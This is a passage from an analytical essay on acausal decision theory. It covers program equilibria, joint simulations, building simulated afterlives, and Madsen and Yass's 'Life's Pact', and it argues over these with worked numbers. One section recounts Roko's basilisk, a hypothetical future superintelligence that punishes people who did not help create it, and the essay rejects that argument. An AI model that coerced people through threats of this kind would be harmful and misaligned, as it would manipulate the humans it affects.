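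Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each of them, and one would then protect her earnings with a password. Her partner would go to jail if he guessed wrong, so he wouldn't try. But if he could easily simulate her choosing the password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator does whatever is best for itself once it knows what the other player will do. This rules out empty threats, as well as promises to give a reward afterwards, when the simulator has nothing left to gain. A host that rewards its simulants therefore needs another reason to keep its word, such as the possibility that a host of its own is watching.

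### Programs that simulate each other

Players can also cooperate without a shared device if each can read the other's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Several researchers independently found a simple solution for the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another, but one extra space in one copy makes both programs defect.

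Another option is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. However, it may be impossible to prove much about an opponent such as a large neural network.

Running the opponent's program and copying its move is easier, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too. The strategy resembles tit for tat in a repeated game, where a player cooperates in the first round and then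 copies the opponent's last move.

If ε is 1 per cent, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 1.04 on average, the same as a defector gets in the joint simulation. Occasional defection is harder to deter. A program that defects with a small probability q gains about 2q from its own defections and loses about 3(1 − ε)q because the opponent copies them. Defecting occasionally doesn't raise its average payoff if ε is at most one third, and neither does any other departure (own calculation).

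In Oesterheld's program, a smaller ε leaves less room for exploitation but makes the chain longer, with an average length of roughly 1/ε. The program also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, although defecting against them would yield a payoff of 5. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld told Filan (2026) that this might not be a mistake. An opponent could choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that first tests how its opponent treats one. A program that meets an unconditional cooperator may therefore be inside that test.

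The program also fails with more than two players. If each of three programs simulates the other two, the simulations multiply faster than they end, and with ε at 1 per cent the chance that they ever finish is about 1 per cent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid this with a different design. Each program uses random numbers to set its own level in the chain, then gives the programs it simulates a shortened list of the same numbers, which puts them at lower levels. If all the real programs also share a source of random numbers, they can reach every outcome the folk theorem allows, apart from borderline cases.

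Cooper and colleagues show that, without a shared source of random numbers, programs that rely only on simulation can't sustain full cooperation in a game with three pirates. The pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off gets 14, and the other two can hold him to 9 only if both hire a lawyer. Programs that draw their random numbers separately don't reliably detect his defection at the same time, so some pirate can always gain by defecting.

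### What separate universes lack

Kovařík and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from superrationality. In a joint simulation, you cooperate because your opponent may see your choice, though in an unusual way. A superrational player cooperates because of a direct, non-causal link between the two choices, which nobody has to observe. Of the three meanings of influence, the joint simulation needs only ordinary causation, together with uncertainty about which copy you are, so it works for people on either side of the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

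This advantage depends on access to the opponent's program. Kovařík and colleagues warn in their paper on costly simulation that even when players can exchange code, one of them might send fake code or change it afterwards. Civilisations in separate universes can't exchange code at all. At best, a host could work out what sorts of civilisation are likely to exist and simulate some of them, but it couldn't check whether any of them matched a real one.

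The players must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real game. This is easy to arrange if the programs receive very little information. For example, two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers and returns the amount to donate, and neither program could detect which run would move real money. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks. A civilisation with its own physicists would be harder to fool, because it can examine its surroundings much more thoroughly.

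Players in a joint simulation know the payoffs, the device and its chance of refusing, and are unsure only of their own level. But Kovařík and colleagues point out that if people learned they lived in a simulation, their whole view of the world would change, and they still wouldn't know who was running it or why. The civilisation in the opening scene has the same problem, and it can't look up a figure corresponding to the 99 per cent in the calculation above.

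Both players appear at every level of a joint simulation, so each can punish the other's defection at the next level up. Simulants, by contrast, never see their host's choice before making their own, and they cannot punish a host that gives them nothing.

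## Building afterlives for simulated ancestors in order to expect one

A simulated civilisation can't see what its host has decided, but it might learn something about hosts from its own decisions. *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, a November 2015 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this idea to life after death. It argues that if humanity is on course to run ancestor simulations and give the people in them a pleasant afterlife, we should become more confident that we live in such a simulation ourselves. The builders would create new people rather than bring back particular dead ones, so the simulated people would be "ancestors" only in the sense that they live as the builders' forebears did.

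### From Newcomb to Calvin

The post starts from disagreement over Newcomb's problem. In the comments, its author cites a survey in which 458 respondents with doctorates in philosophy took both boxes and 348 took one. So many people will act to fit an outcome that is already settled. The post also gives the example of Calvinists. Calvin taught that God has already chosen whom to save and that living well cannot change his choice. A believer may still live devoutly and take that as a sign of having been chosen, much as a one-boxer treats taking only one box as a sign that the million is there.

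The next premise is that humanity's own decisions are evidence about whether almost no advanced civilisation runs ancestor simulations, which is one of Bostrom's three possibilities. The post adds that most people would like an afterlife, especially one shared with people they have lost. Nothing seems to rule out a simulation that moves its inhabitants, when they die, to a second stage where they live together for a very long but finite time. The post concludes that if we are heading towards building such simulations, we have more reason to expect an afterlife.

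The remaining steps concern why people would build these simulations. One-boxers who want an afterlife would have a special reason to help, since they might feel that they were securing one for themselves and for relatives who had already died. Two-boxers would reject that reasoning, but they should still note that such one-boxers exist, because similar people one level up may have built our world. Altruists might build heavens for the sake of the inhabitants. The post describes a hypothetical secular movement whose members donate to the cause after a death in the family. Even a sceptic might contribute on the small chance of a reward lasting trillions of lifetimes.

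### How confident the builders could be

Suppose there are on average N simulated histories for every unsimulated one, each with the same number of people, and that a share h of the simulations include an afterlife. If you have no other evidence about which history you are in, your credence that you will have an afterlife should be

hN / (N + 1)

With N = 1,000 and h = 0.5, the credence is 500/1,001, or just under 50 per cent (own illustration). Adding more simulations soon makes little difference. One simulation per unsimulated history would already give 25 per cent and fifty would give 49 per cent, but no number of simulations can raise the credence above h. For people who want to expect an afterlife, the share of simulations that include one therefore matters more than how many simulations civilisations run.

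Both N and h describe civilisations in general, so building heavens of our own would not add to the number of worlds above us. It could only change our estimate of what other builders do. The post illustrates this with invented figures for a reader's credence that she is simulated. It is 2 per cent when she reads the post, 4 per cent when a movement starts raising money, 20 per cent when people have built the simulations but not switched them on, and 50 per cent when they are running. With trillions running, it is still only 60 per cent, although the formula would put it near 100 if she were sure that other civilisations did the same.

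One commenter objects that if heavens are common and long, we should expect to be in one already. Suppose each afterlife in the example above lasts a thousand lifetimes. More than 99 per cent of all experienced time would then be in heaven (own calculation), but we are on Earth. The objection assumes that you are a random sample from all moments of experience, including those you know are not yours. Bostrom's argument needs only a weaker rule, under which you spread your credence over the positions you might actually occupy. You know that you aren't in heaven, so the relevant comparison is between simulated and unsimulated people who have not yet died.

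### Whether building is news about our hosts

A commenter called Lumifer objects that our world either is a simulation or isn't, and nothing we build can change that. Another, gjm, replies that the argument doesn't depend on changing it. If civilisations like ours generally go on to build simulated heavens, we are more likely to be in one than if they generally don't, and what our own civilisation does is some evidence of whether they do. A causal decision theorist can accept this and be glad to learn that humanity was going to build heavens, but she would see no reason to build them just to get that evidence.

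What our civilisation does could be strong or weak evidence about what others do. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that nine in ten civilisations at our stage go on to build heavens, and a 90 per cent chance that only one in a hundred do. If ours then builds them, the probability of the first case rises to 91 per cent. If you have seen only an enthusiastic movement to build them, which you think is twice as likely in the first case, it rises to just 18 per cent (own illustration). gjm thinks even an enthusiastic response to the post would probably justify at most a tiny increase in confidence, because so much else could prevent the simulations. Lumifer doubts that we can learn anything this way, since we know of only one intelligent species, and asks whether our laboratory experiments are evidence that we live in a petri dish.

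Much of the evidence is also available before anyone builds a heaven. If the existence of people who want to build heavens is already evidence about our hosts, as argued in the post, then building them adds only evidence that such people follow through. An evidential reasoner already confident of that would gain very little by building them. The tickle defence is the same argument applied to smoking.

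Philosophers even disagree about whether running ancestor simulations would raise the odds that we live in one. Bostrom writes that if we ran them, we would have to conclude that we live in one. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but cautions against assuming that finding lots of simulations would raise the odds. In another version of the abstract, Thomas claims to refute the common view that running simulations ourselves must raise them.

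The inference can fail if hosts rarely let simulated worlds run simulations of their own. Suppose every unsimulated civilisation runs 1,000 simulations, but hosts let only one in 10,000 of these worlds last long enough to run its own. Before we build anything, we should be 99.9 per cent confident that we are simulated. But among civilisations that do run simulations, there is only one simulated civilisation for every ten unsimulated ones. Once we had built our heavens, our confidence that we were simulated should drop to about 9 per cent (own illustration), and our hope of an afterlife would drop with it. Hosts may have a reason to stop such worlds early, because, as Bostrom notes, simulating a civilisation full of computers could take too much computing power.

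The commenter jacobcannell connects the two levels more closely by having future civilisations re-create actual history. The original person and the simulated versions would then make the same major decisions, including whether to support such simulations. This relies on shared computation, and it is more convincing for near-copies than for the strangers in the original post. But gjm thinks that the information needed to reconstruct people who died long ago is too scattered to recover. jacobcannell also concedes that there is no heaven for the original person if they die, so the scheme leaves out the first generation.

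### Who would pay

Simulating afterlives may take only a small share of an advanced civilisation's computing power. If an afterlife needs about as much computing per year as a life, then on Bostrom's higher estimate for simulating human history, giving everyone in it a trillion further lifetimes would take 10⁴⁸ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could do this in about twelve days, and could provide the 500 heavens of the earlier example in about sixteen years (own calculation). A civilisation might have many such computers. However, simulating worlds that build planet-sized computers of their own would take far more computing.

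Someone would still have to want to build these afterlives. gjm points out that it is easier to explain why a civilisation would run any simulations than why it would run huge numbers. The people able to run them might also need the reassurance least, because they could already have made their own lives very long. Any comfort the afterlives gave would reach everyone in the civilisation, whether or not they had contributed, so each generation could leave the work to the next and still expect the same afterlife.

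This settles the matter for a causal reasoner unless she is an altruist. An evidential reasoner might think that if her generation passes the job on, generations elsewhere probably do too, and the afterlives never get built. But postponing the work is much weaker evidence that nobody will build them than refusing outright, because a civilisation can still build them a thousand years late. Another commenter says the scheme doesn't work, comparing it to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma in the hope that the other player is superrational.

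Altruists don't need a link to other worlds to have a reason to build heavens, and heavens built out of kindness would be just as good evidence about our simulators as those built in the hope of receiving one. However, gjm asks why anyone able to create happy minds would first put them through the early twenty-first century. The argument requires that first stage, because people who went straight to heaven would never be in our position, so their existence wouldn't be evidence about where we are. To have grounds to expect an afterlife themselves, the builders must make people live through wars and diseases like ours, and an altruist would probably prefer to skip that stage.

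The post's appeal to enormous rewards doesn't remove these difficulties. The post suggests that raising the probability of a trillion-lifetime afterlife from 0.001 to 0.01 could be selfishly rational. Taken at face value, those figures give an expected gain of nine billion lifetimes (own calculation). But the size of the reward isn't evidence that a donation changes the probability at all, and a rival cult could promise a trillion lifetimes for doing the opposite.

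### Hells and punishments

A commenter points out that some simulators might be cruel. The post's author replies that this is a further reason to build heavens, since each one makes hell less likely, just as adding white marbles to an urn makes you less likely to draw a black one. Suppose that, of the 1,000 simulations per unsimulated history, 500 lead to heaven and 10 to hell. Your chance of hell is then about 1 per cent, and another 1,000 heavens would halve it (own illustration).

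This helps only people who already think simulations are common. If you had been almost sure that nobody was simulating you, evidence that civilisations run simulations would raise your chance of hell from nearly nothing to 1 per cent and give you a 50 per cent chance of heaven. That prospect is worse than no afterlife if hell is more than fifty times as bad as heaven is good.

The post also mentions, without developing the idea, that higher worlds might punish lower ones that build no heavens, until nearly every simulation had one. A host might want this because it treats its simulants as a sample of civilisations like itself, so their failure to build heavens would be evidence against its own chances of an afterlife. If simulants expected the punishment, they would have an ordinary causal reason to build one.

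But a host that used threats to make its simulants build afterlives would learn only that threats work, not what civilisations do when left alone. It might still hope that a host above it was forcing everyone in the same way, but the chain depends on the top-level civilisation starting to punish even though nobody is above it. The simulants would also have to guess that the rule existed, since no host has announced one. And a host that carried out the threat would create more hells.

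### The heaven clause

A later LessWrong post, *the simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause*, better explains why anybody would run so many simulations. The post is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT, so it was written at least seven years after its predecessor. It is presented as a thought experiment, and the forum's moderators judged that it didn't quite meet their standard for new users.

In this account, the simulations are built to make forecasts. Hedge funds want to know how markets would react to an invasion of Taiwan, and armies want to test their war plans. Simple models of human behaviour are not accurate enough, so clients pay for simulated people with realistic minds and a realistic evolutionary past. Restraint is difficult because a country or company that gave up the best simulations on ethical grounds would lose to a competitor that didn't. The builders can't remove the suffering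 either, since a world without earthquakes or bone cancer would give unreliable predictions.

An afterlife avoids that problem because it begins after the simulation has produced its data. The post proposes that society should insist on a "heaven clause", under which simulated people live on in peace once their world has served its purpose. It suggests that companies might agree for the sake of their reputations. In the formula, commercial demand supplies N, so the campaign only has to raise h. Commercial demand also answers gjm's question about the first stage, since the clients want simulated people who live in a world like ours.

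The post grants that a heaven clause would not create an afterlife for us, because whether we have one is presumably already settled. It would show that at least some civilisations in our position provide one, and more generous and verifiable terms would be stronger evidence. The post adds that if we ran realistic simulations without any aftercare, most people would infer that they should not expect an afterlife either, and society might find that hard to bear. The commercial motive poses a danger, however. An analyst who wants to know how a war in 2180 turns out might run the simulation to 2190 and then switch it off, and without a clause the client has no reason to pay to keep it running.

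### Refusing to simulate

The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. Someone who thinks life in an ancestor simulation would be bad, or too likely to end suddenly, could favour committing never to run one, since that commitment would be evidence that civilisations like ours don't run them.

A game in *Simulation argument meets decision theory* shows how this might work. A woman can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates a thousand exact copies of her. Each copy faces what looks like the same choice, but the copies' computers simulate nobody. The woman gets 1 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", while a copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". Nobody cares about anyone else's payoff.

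Whoever you are, pressing "sim" earns you an extra 0.1, so a causal reasoner presses it. But if all the players choose alike, choosing "sim" means you are almost certainly a copy with an expected payoff of about 0.2, while choosing "not sim" means there are no copies and you get 0.9 (own calculation). A player who treats her choice as settling what everyone in her position does should therefore choose "not sim".

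Refraining from simulating ancestors costs a civilisation almost nothing, but the ban must hold nearly everywhere. If one civilisation in a hundred breaks it and runs 100,000 simulations, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated one. To bring the chance of being simulated below 1 per cent, no more than about one civilisation in ten million could break the ban on that scale (own calculation). Bostrom notes that agreement about the ethics would not be enough, because advanced civilisations would also need to stop any wealthy individual who disagreed.

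An updateless civilisation would keep the ban on ancestor simulations even after proving that its own universe was too large for a similar one to simulate. It would then have nothing to fear from such simulations, but civilisations that broke the ban once they were safe would be the ones that created large numbers of simulated people. Even if every civilisation kept the ban, it would cover only simulations of a civilisation's own past, so a civilisation in a universe with different physics could still be simulating ours.

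## Life's Pact: simulate other worlds and reward those who do the same

The simulated heavens described so far would go to everyone in a simulation, including people who never built a heaven themselves, so a selfish causal reasoner would have no reason to help build them. Life's Pact, as in the opening scene, rewards only simulants who go on to reward simulants of their own.

Christian Madsen and Mako Yass presented the pact on LessWrong in 2016 or 2017. Madsen had the original idea, and Yass, a logic and computer science graduate, answered the comments. They call the general study of such agreements Compat, and Life's Pact is the agreement they expect most living species to adopt. Yass did not claim to be certain and said the main hope was that somebody would find the flaw. By 2020, Yass no longer thought the pact's rewards could make up for what its adherents give up.

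### What a steward does

The pact is meant for civilisations that are about to gain enormous computing power. A civilisation that adheres to it becomes a steward. It sets aside part of its computing power and does the following:

1. It searches at random for laws of physics that could support life.
2. It simulates each such world from random starting conditions until the world's heat death, when no usable energy is left.
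3. It watches the living things that appear and finds those that adhere to the pact themselves.
4. It rewards them.

The steward can pay the reward inside the original simulation by suspending the laws of physics, for example by letting the adherents reverse the growth of disorder. It can also move willing adherents to a second simulation. The second simulation doesn't need accurate physics, so it should need less computing power, and Yass expects it could last far longer than the world the adherents came from.

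An adherent is an agent who rewards adherents, so the definition is recursive, like that of Hofstadter's superrationality. A steward therefore has to check that a simulated civilisation both ran the simulations and rewarded its own simulants. This gives stewards a reason to keep their word, since each may itself be simulated by a host that is checking whether it rewards its simulants.

People alive today need to do very little under the pact. Yass thinks that an advanced AI would work it out unaided, so AI researchers don't need to know about it, and that there are few rewards for anyone now living. Yass says the idea would be refuted if we woke up in a pleasant but roughly simulated world before humanity had built such simulations or committed to building them. In that case, the steward would have rewarded us before finding out whether we adhered.

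### Why the worlds must look unsimulated

From inside, a steward's simulation looks just like a universe with no host. If every simulated world had visible gods, a top-level civilisation that searched for gods and found none would know that nobody was simulating it. It could expect no reward, so it would have no selfish reason to run simulations, and the worlds it might have simulated would get nothing. Top-level civilisations therefore have this motive only if some simulated civilisations have the same evidence as they do.

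We have the same reason for secrecy. We see no sign of a host, so we want hosts to reward civilisations that see no sign of one. By superrational reasoning, we should then reward such civilisations ourselves. Simulations inside simulations are a by-product of keeping everyone uncertain. Yass concedes that they are otherwise almost useless, since the outermost host could run the inner worlds directly and more efficiently.

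If stewards helped visibly, civilisations that saw no help would have less reason to keep the pact. Suppose a civilisation thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has a steward. If nine in ten stewards left obvious signs of their presence, a civilisation that looked carefully and found none should lower its estimate to about 9 per cent (own calculation). It would then probably devote fewer resources to its own simulants.

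Yass is unsure whether the pact has to forbid all intervention. A steward might safely perform miracles in front of unreliable witnesses, as long as it avoided well-connected sceptics, archivists and superintelligences. But a future AI could run statistical tests on every surviving record, and hiding more than a few miracles from those tests might take more effort than they were worth.

In a later proposal, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), simulators can save resources by leaving some details inaccurate and editing the inhabitants' beliefs so that nobody notices. This would be risky for a steward, which needs to know what a civilisation does when it reasons for itself, because the edits might change that reasoning.

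One commenter asked Yass why, if the pact works, we don't live in a world where people earn their reward just by pressing a button or saying some magic words. Such a world would be much easier for a steward to simulate than one with physics. Yass replied that the pact has to influence universes that are not simulations, since those can provide the richest and longest-lasting heavens. A civilisation in such a universe has no button to press, so if stewards rewarded only people who had one, it would know that it would not be rewarded.

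The reply explains why stewards would not build button worlds. Other simulators might build them for their own reasons, but that would not count against the pact either. We know we have no button, so we should compare ourselves only with civilisations that have none. The same reasoning answers gjm's question about why anyone would put simulated people through a world like ours before a heaven. A steward does it because it may be in that first stage itself. The drawback is that it must leave the wars and diseases of its simulated worlds alone.

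### Two links in the argument

The pact involves both causal and acausal influence, although Yass told a critic that none of it is causal. Inside a running simulation, the steward watches its simulants and rewards those who adhere, so their adherence causes the reward. The acausal part is the claim that by adhering, a civilisation makes it more likely that it has a steward.

A small model separates the two (own model). Let c be the cost of adhering, R the value of the reward, and p the probability that you live in a simulation run by a steward. You get the reward only if you adhere and have a steward, so the expected gain from adhering is

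pR − c

Adhering can be worthwhile even without acausal influence. A causal reasoner treats p as fixed and adheres if pR is greater than c. For example, if adhering means giving up 1 unit and the reward is worth 1,000, it is worth adhering whenever p is above 0.1 per cent.

It is hard to show that p is high enough, because p depends on what other civilisations do. Suppose p is 5 per cent if most civilisations adhere to the pact, and 0.05 per cent if most refuse, since a few would still adhere. These values give the following expected gains.

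| | Others generally adhere | Others generally refuse |
|---|---|---|
| You adhere | 50 − 1 = 49 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| You refuse | 0 | 0 |

Adhering is better if others adhere, and refusing is better if they refuse, so neither choice is dominant and this is not a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a causal reasoner should adhere if she thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that civilisations generally do (own calculation). If she is more pessimistic, she should refuse. Other civilisations that reason the same way will also refuse, and her pessimism will prove justified. Both policies are ratifiable, as in Dorothea's game.

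A superrational reasoner expects civilisations that reason as she does to choose as she does, so she compares a payoff of 49 if everyone adheres with 0 if everyone refuses, and adheres. Madsen and Yass rely on this reasoning when they say that a choice made in isolation raises the probability that like-minded agents have made the same choice. They describe the pact as giving birth to itself, because a civilisation that finds no benevolent host has a reason to behave like one, and doing so makes it more likely that such a host exists.

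You have a steward only if some civilisation is able to simulate your world, its search reaches a world like yours, and it adheres to the pact. Even with superrationality, however, your own choice bears at most on whether it adheres. In the example, p is only 5 per cent even if every civilisation that could adhere does so. If a realistic ceiling were below 0.1 per cent, no argument about shared reasoning would make the pact worthwhile under the example's other assumptions.

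There are other arguments that a simulator would take an interest in us. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* claims that an acausal trader would want to simulate our period because it comes shortly before civilisation can make binding deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment would contain information that traders wanted to buy. If this is right, a simulator is more likely to be watching how we behave. But a trader might want something from us other than adherence to the pact, and only rewards for adherence add to p in the model.

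*Beyond Astronomical Waste* discusses why simulators might let simulated beings out into a larger universe. Its reasons include altruism and wanting someone to talk to, as well as acausal trade. A host that freed simulated beings out of altruism would benefit them, but if it would free them whether or not they had run any simulations, they would have no selfish reason to run them.

### Why reward and not punish

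A steward could also try to enforce the pact by harming civilisations that refuse. The best-known threat of this kind is Roko's basilisk, named after Roko Mijic, who described it on LessWrong in July 2010. He suggested that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but did not work to create it. The AI could not affect anyone before it existed, but people who foresaw the punishment might help create it to avoid being punished.

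Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's co-founder, removed the post and banned the subject for five years. He also rejected the argument, pointing out that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed, and that acausal blackmail would require humans to know more about the future AI than they do.

Stewards also need a motive to follow through, since they reward their simulants only after the simulants have done what was wanted. The solution above, that each steward may have a host checking on it, would work for threats as well, because a host could punish civilisations that failed to punish. So this solution cannot explain why the pact uses rewards rather than threats.

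When a commenter asked for the reason, Yass replied that there is a limit to how much harm such a pact can threaten. If agents would expect to be worse off with the pact than without it, they won't bring it into existence. The numbers above show how this works. Replace the reward of 1,000 with a punishment of 1,000 for refusing, and leave the other figures unchanged (own calculation):

| | Others generally adhere | Others generally refuse |
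|---|---|---|
| You adhere | −1 | −1 |
| You refuse | −50 | −0.5 |

If other civilisations adhere, it is better to lose 1 than to risk the punishment, so a causal reasoner who expects them to adhere will give in. But a superrational reasoner compares −1 if everyone adheres with −0.5 if everyone refuses, and refuses. She accepted the reward pact by the same reasoning. If everyone adhered to the threat, they would all spend resources on simulations and get nothing in return.

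Her refusal makes sense only if punishers are rare when most civilisations refuse. If a few determined civilisations kept the chance of living under a punisher above 0.1 per cent, she would do better to comply. Yass was unsure but saw no useful role for punishment, even alongside the reward, because most versions seemed to introduce inefficiencies.

Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is less damaging to Life's Pact than to the basilisk. A human reader in 2010 had to guess the policy of a mind far more capable than their own, whereas a civilisation deciding whether to become a steward is thinking about agents who face the same decision. It still has to guess how closely their reasoning resembles its own.

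### Whether the reward reaches the adherent

A commenter also objected that a steward cannot reward the world it has found, but can only simulate a different, happier one. The objection treats a world as the whole history that follows from a given set of laws and starting state. In that history, the adherents grow old and die. When the steward suspends the laws, its computer stops simulating that history and starts simulating another that was identical up to that moment. The happy people in the new history may be only copies of the adherents.

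Yass replied that the influence is not causal. This misses the point, because the commenter was asking who gets the reward. That depends partly on whether the adherent also exists outside the steward's computer.

Suppose she exists only there. Then nobody computes what would have happened to her if the laws had not been broken. If the steward improves her surroundings, she herself benefits and isn't replaced by a luckier person, just as a patient isn't replaced when a doctor saves her life.

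Moving her to a second simulation is more controversial because the steward has to stop one computation and start another from a record of her mind. According to patternism, a person is a pattern of mental activity, regardless of what carries it out, so she survives the move. Someone who thinks that a person is one continuous physical process will say that she has ended and that a new person is enjoying her heaven. A steward could avoid the dispute by giving every reward inside the original simulation, but that would presumably take more resources.

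Suppose the same history also takes place in an unsimulated universe, as it must if every possible universe exists. No steward can intervene there. But until the reward arrives, the adherent can't tell whether she is the simulated or the unsimulated version, so she can expect the reward with probability p. Newcomb's problem involves the same self-locating uncertainty when the predictor simulates the player. The adherent can have this uncertainty without believing that she and the other version are one person. If she is unsimulated, she gives up c and gets nothing.

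Madsen relied on a stronger form of patternism. In Yass's summary, the self moves on to whichever experience is most likely to come next, however small a share of the multiverse contains it. The simulated and unsimulated adherents would then be the same person. When the unsimulated one died, she would carry on in the steward's heaven, so even a top-level civilisation could be rewarded.

This resembles quantum immortality, an idea based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* illustrates it with an example from the physicist Euan Squires. Someone plays a form of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement determines whether they die instantly. They are dead in one branch and alive in another. If there is no afterlife, they can't experience the first, so they should always expect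 to survive.

If this is right, p can be very small, provided that stewards continue your experience more often than anything else does. Suppose a steward's heaven continues your experience in 0.1 per cent of cases, something else continues it in 0.01 per cent, and you die in all the others. On the ordinary view, you have a 0.1 per cent chance of heaven. If you disregard every case where you would experience nothing, the chance is about 91 per cent (own illustration).

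Yass feared that some of those other ways would be terrible, since unknown simulators might continue a dead person's experience for purposes of their own. One of the original motives for Compat was to avoid such "surreal hells". Yass called the prospect a small default punishment for refusing, although no steward would inflict it. A commenter thought that continuations produced by quantum chance would have very little weight and would mostly be vague and absurd rather than painful.

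A more basic reason to doubt the argument is that it requires ignoring almost all the cases in which you die. By the same reasoning, it would be reasonable to accept a 99.9 per cent risk of instant death in exchange for a pleasant life in the remaining branches, which few people would agree to. Yass later abandoned this defence too, deciding that continuing to exist means little to living things if it comes with a drastic loss of measure. Without this defence, p has to be large enough on the ordinary view.

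The question of identity also affects whether stewards need to simulate the original worlds. *Acausal normalcy* argues that agents can reach acausal agreements more efficiently by writing proofs about each other than by simulating each other. A commenter on Life's Pact had a similar idea, in which stewards would prove that a world complied and then identify the heaven that went with it. On Madsen's view, that might be enough if the steward could work out the adherents' memories without simulating their lives. On the ordinary view, nobody facing the choice would be inside a simulation, so p would be zero and there would be no reason to adhere.

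### Whether other civilisations would find the same pact

Madsen and Yass call the pact "primal", meaning that most living things would eventually discover it, much as they would discover mathematics, and recognise it as the obvious one to settle on. The claim matters because a steward rewards adherence to its own pact. If civilisations settled on many different pacts, a civilisation that followed one would usually have a steward that rewarded another.

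Part of the claim is plausible. A version of the pact could also require every civilisation to paint its moon blue, but no steward benefits from blue moons, so civilisations choosing a rule for all of them would leave that requirement out. The remaining requirements are closely tied to what each civilisation wants, because each civilisation does for its simulants what it hopes its own host will do for it.

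The pact still leaves many details open, including how much computing power a steward must contribute and whether a whole civilisation can adhere on behalf of members who object. Yass wants civilisations to commit never to run ancestor simulations, but others might regard these as the most natural kind. Two civilisations that agree on the general idea could therefore fail each other's tests.

Writers with similar interests have also arrived at different pacts. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, like Life's Pact, involves simulating worlds with completely different physics, whose inhabitants may never learn who is watching. But it aims to make strong agents protect weak ones, so its simulators would look for kindness to the weak, whether or not a civilisation ran simulations. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) proposes a union of superintelligences. These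 authors share a planet and many ideas about decision theory. Civilisations with different bodies and laws of physics have much less in common, so they may be even less likely to arrive at the same pact.

Madsen and Yass invited anyone who had invented the pact independently to come forward, joking that it wouldn't be a very good acausal pact if nobody did. One reader, who had once been religious, replied that they had, but wanted direct scientific evidence before taking the idea seriously. A single reply from a reader of the same forum is very weak evidence about civilisations elsewhere.

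Yass also argued that people already act superrationally. They vote, fund projects in advance and go to war even though one person's contribution rarely makes a difference. Yass thinks this is partly because they sense that if they held back, others like them would too. If evolution regularly produces such minds, more civilisations might accept the pact. But a sense of duty or pressure from neighbours could explain the same behaviour, and most of Hofstadter's friends defected when he asked them directly whether they would cooperate.

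Another commenter saw no reason for any species to adopt the pact and called the explanation mostly wishful thinking. Yass partly agreed, replying that this kind of decision theory is wishful thinking that makes itself correct, like the shared myths that hold a society together. But people who share a myth can see and respond to one another, so their confidence spreads by ordinary causes. A civilisation's confidence in the pact can't spread to its host this way. In the model above, pessimism is as self-fulfilling as hope, and superrationality is the only reason to favour hope. Hope also can't create a host if no civilisation is able to simulate us.

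Yass recognised the danger in an idea that, in the words of the post's discussion, "boosts its own probability just for being thought about". The pact has its own gods, heavens and duties, and Yass hoped it might help to reconcile believers and agnostics. But Yass told the formerly religious reader that such theories are dangerous for people with that background, and agreed that the reader might be right to avoid the idea.

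## Life's Pact: whether the rewards can cover the costs

Adhering to Life's Pact is worthwhile only if the chance of having a steward, multiplied by the value of the reward, exceeds the value of what adherents give up. In a later comment on the pact, Yass outlined a proof that it never does, arguing that universes able to simulate ours have too little measure for their simulations to matter.

### Complex hosts have little measure

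Yass's outline assumes that a universe has less measure the more complex its laws of physics are, and that a universe able to simulate ours must have laws far more complex than ours, because otherwise its inhabitants wouldn't have the resources for the computers. If both premises are true, almost all civilisations like ours are unsimulated. Yass concluded that the chance of having a steward is too small for even the largest possible reward to justify running the simulations, but admitted to not having done the calculation.

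The first premise comes from the Solomonoff prior, a rule for assigning probabilities to strings of data before seeing any evidence. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the rule adds up the weights of all the programs that print a given string. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The rule can be applied to universes by treating a universe's history as a very long string and its laws and starting state as the program that prints it.

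If a host's program is 20 bits longer than ours, the host has about a millionth of our universe's measure, because 2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million. It would have to run about a million simulations of our world for the simulated copies together to have as much measure as the unsimulated original (own calculation).

However, a program's length depends on the programming language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that changing the language changes the weights by a bounded but possibly large factor. A 20-bit gap is small enough that another language could remove or reverse it. Yass also regarded the prior as only a heuristic that better reasoners would probably replace.

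The second premise is more doubtful. A host needs more computing power than its simulation uses, but that power might come from size and time rather than complex laws. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, yet a large enough grid can run any computation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe that produces agents with goals. Because the Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program runs, a huge, slow universe with simple laws could have more measure than ours and still simulate it.

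The inhabitants of such a universe would still have to give up computing power they could use for other things. Yass also suspected that a computer built under the rules of the Game of Life would be much larger than one of ours and take more resources to build. Nobody knows how computing power varies with the complexity of physical laws. Yass accepted that the pact might still work if computing power grew fast enough to make up for the loss of measure.

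### Counting running time

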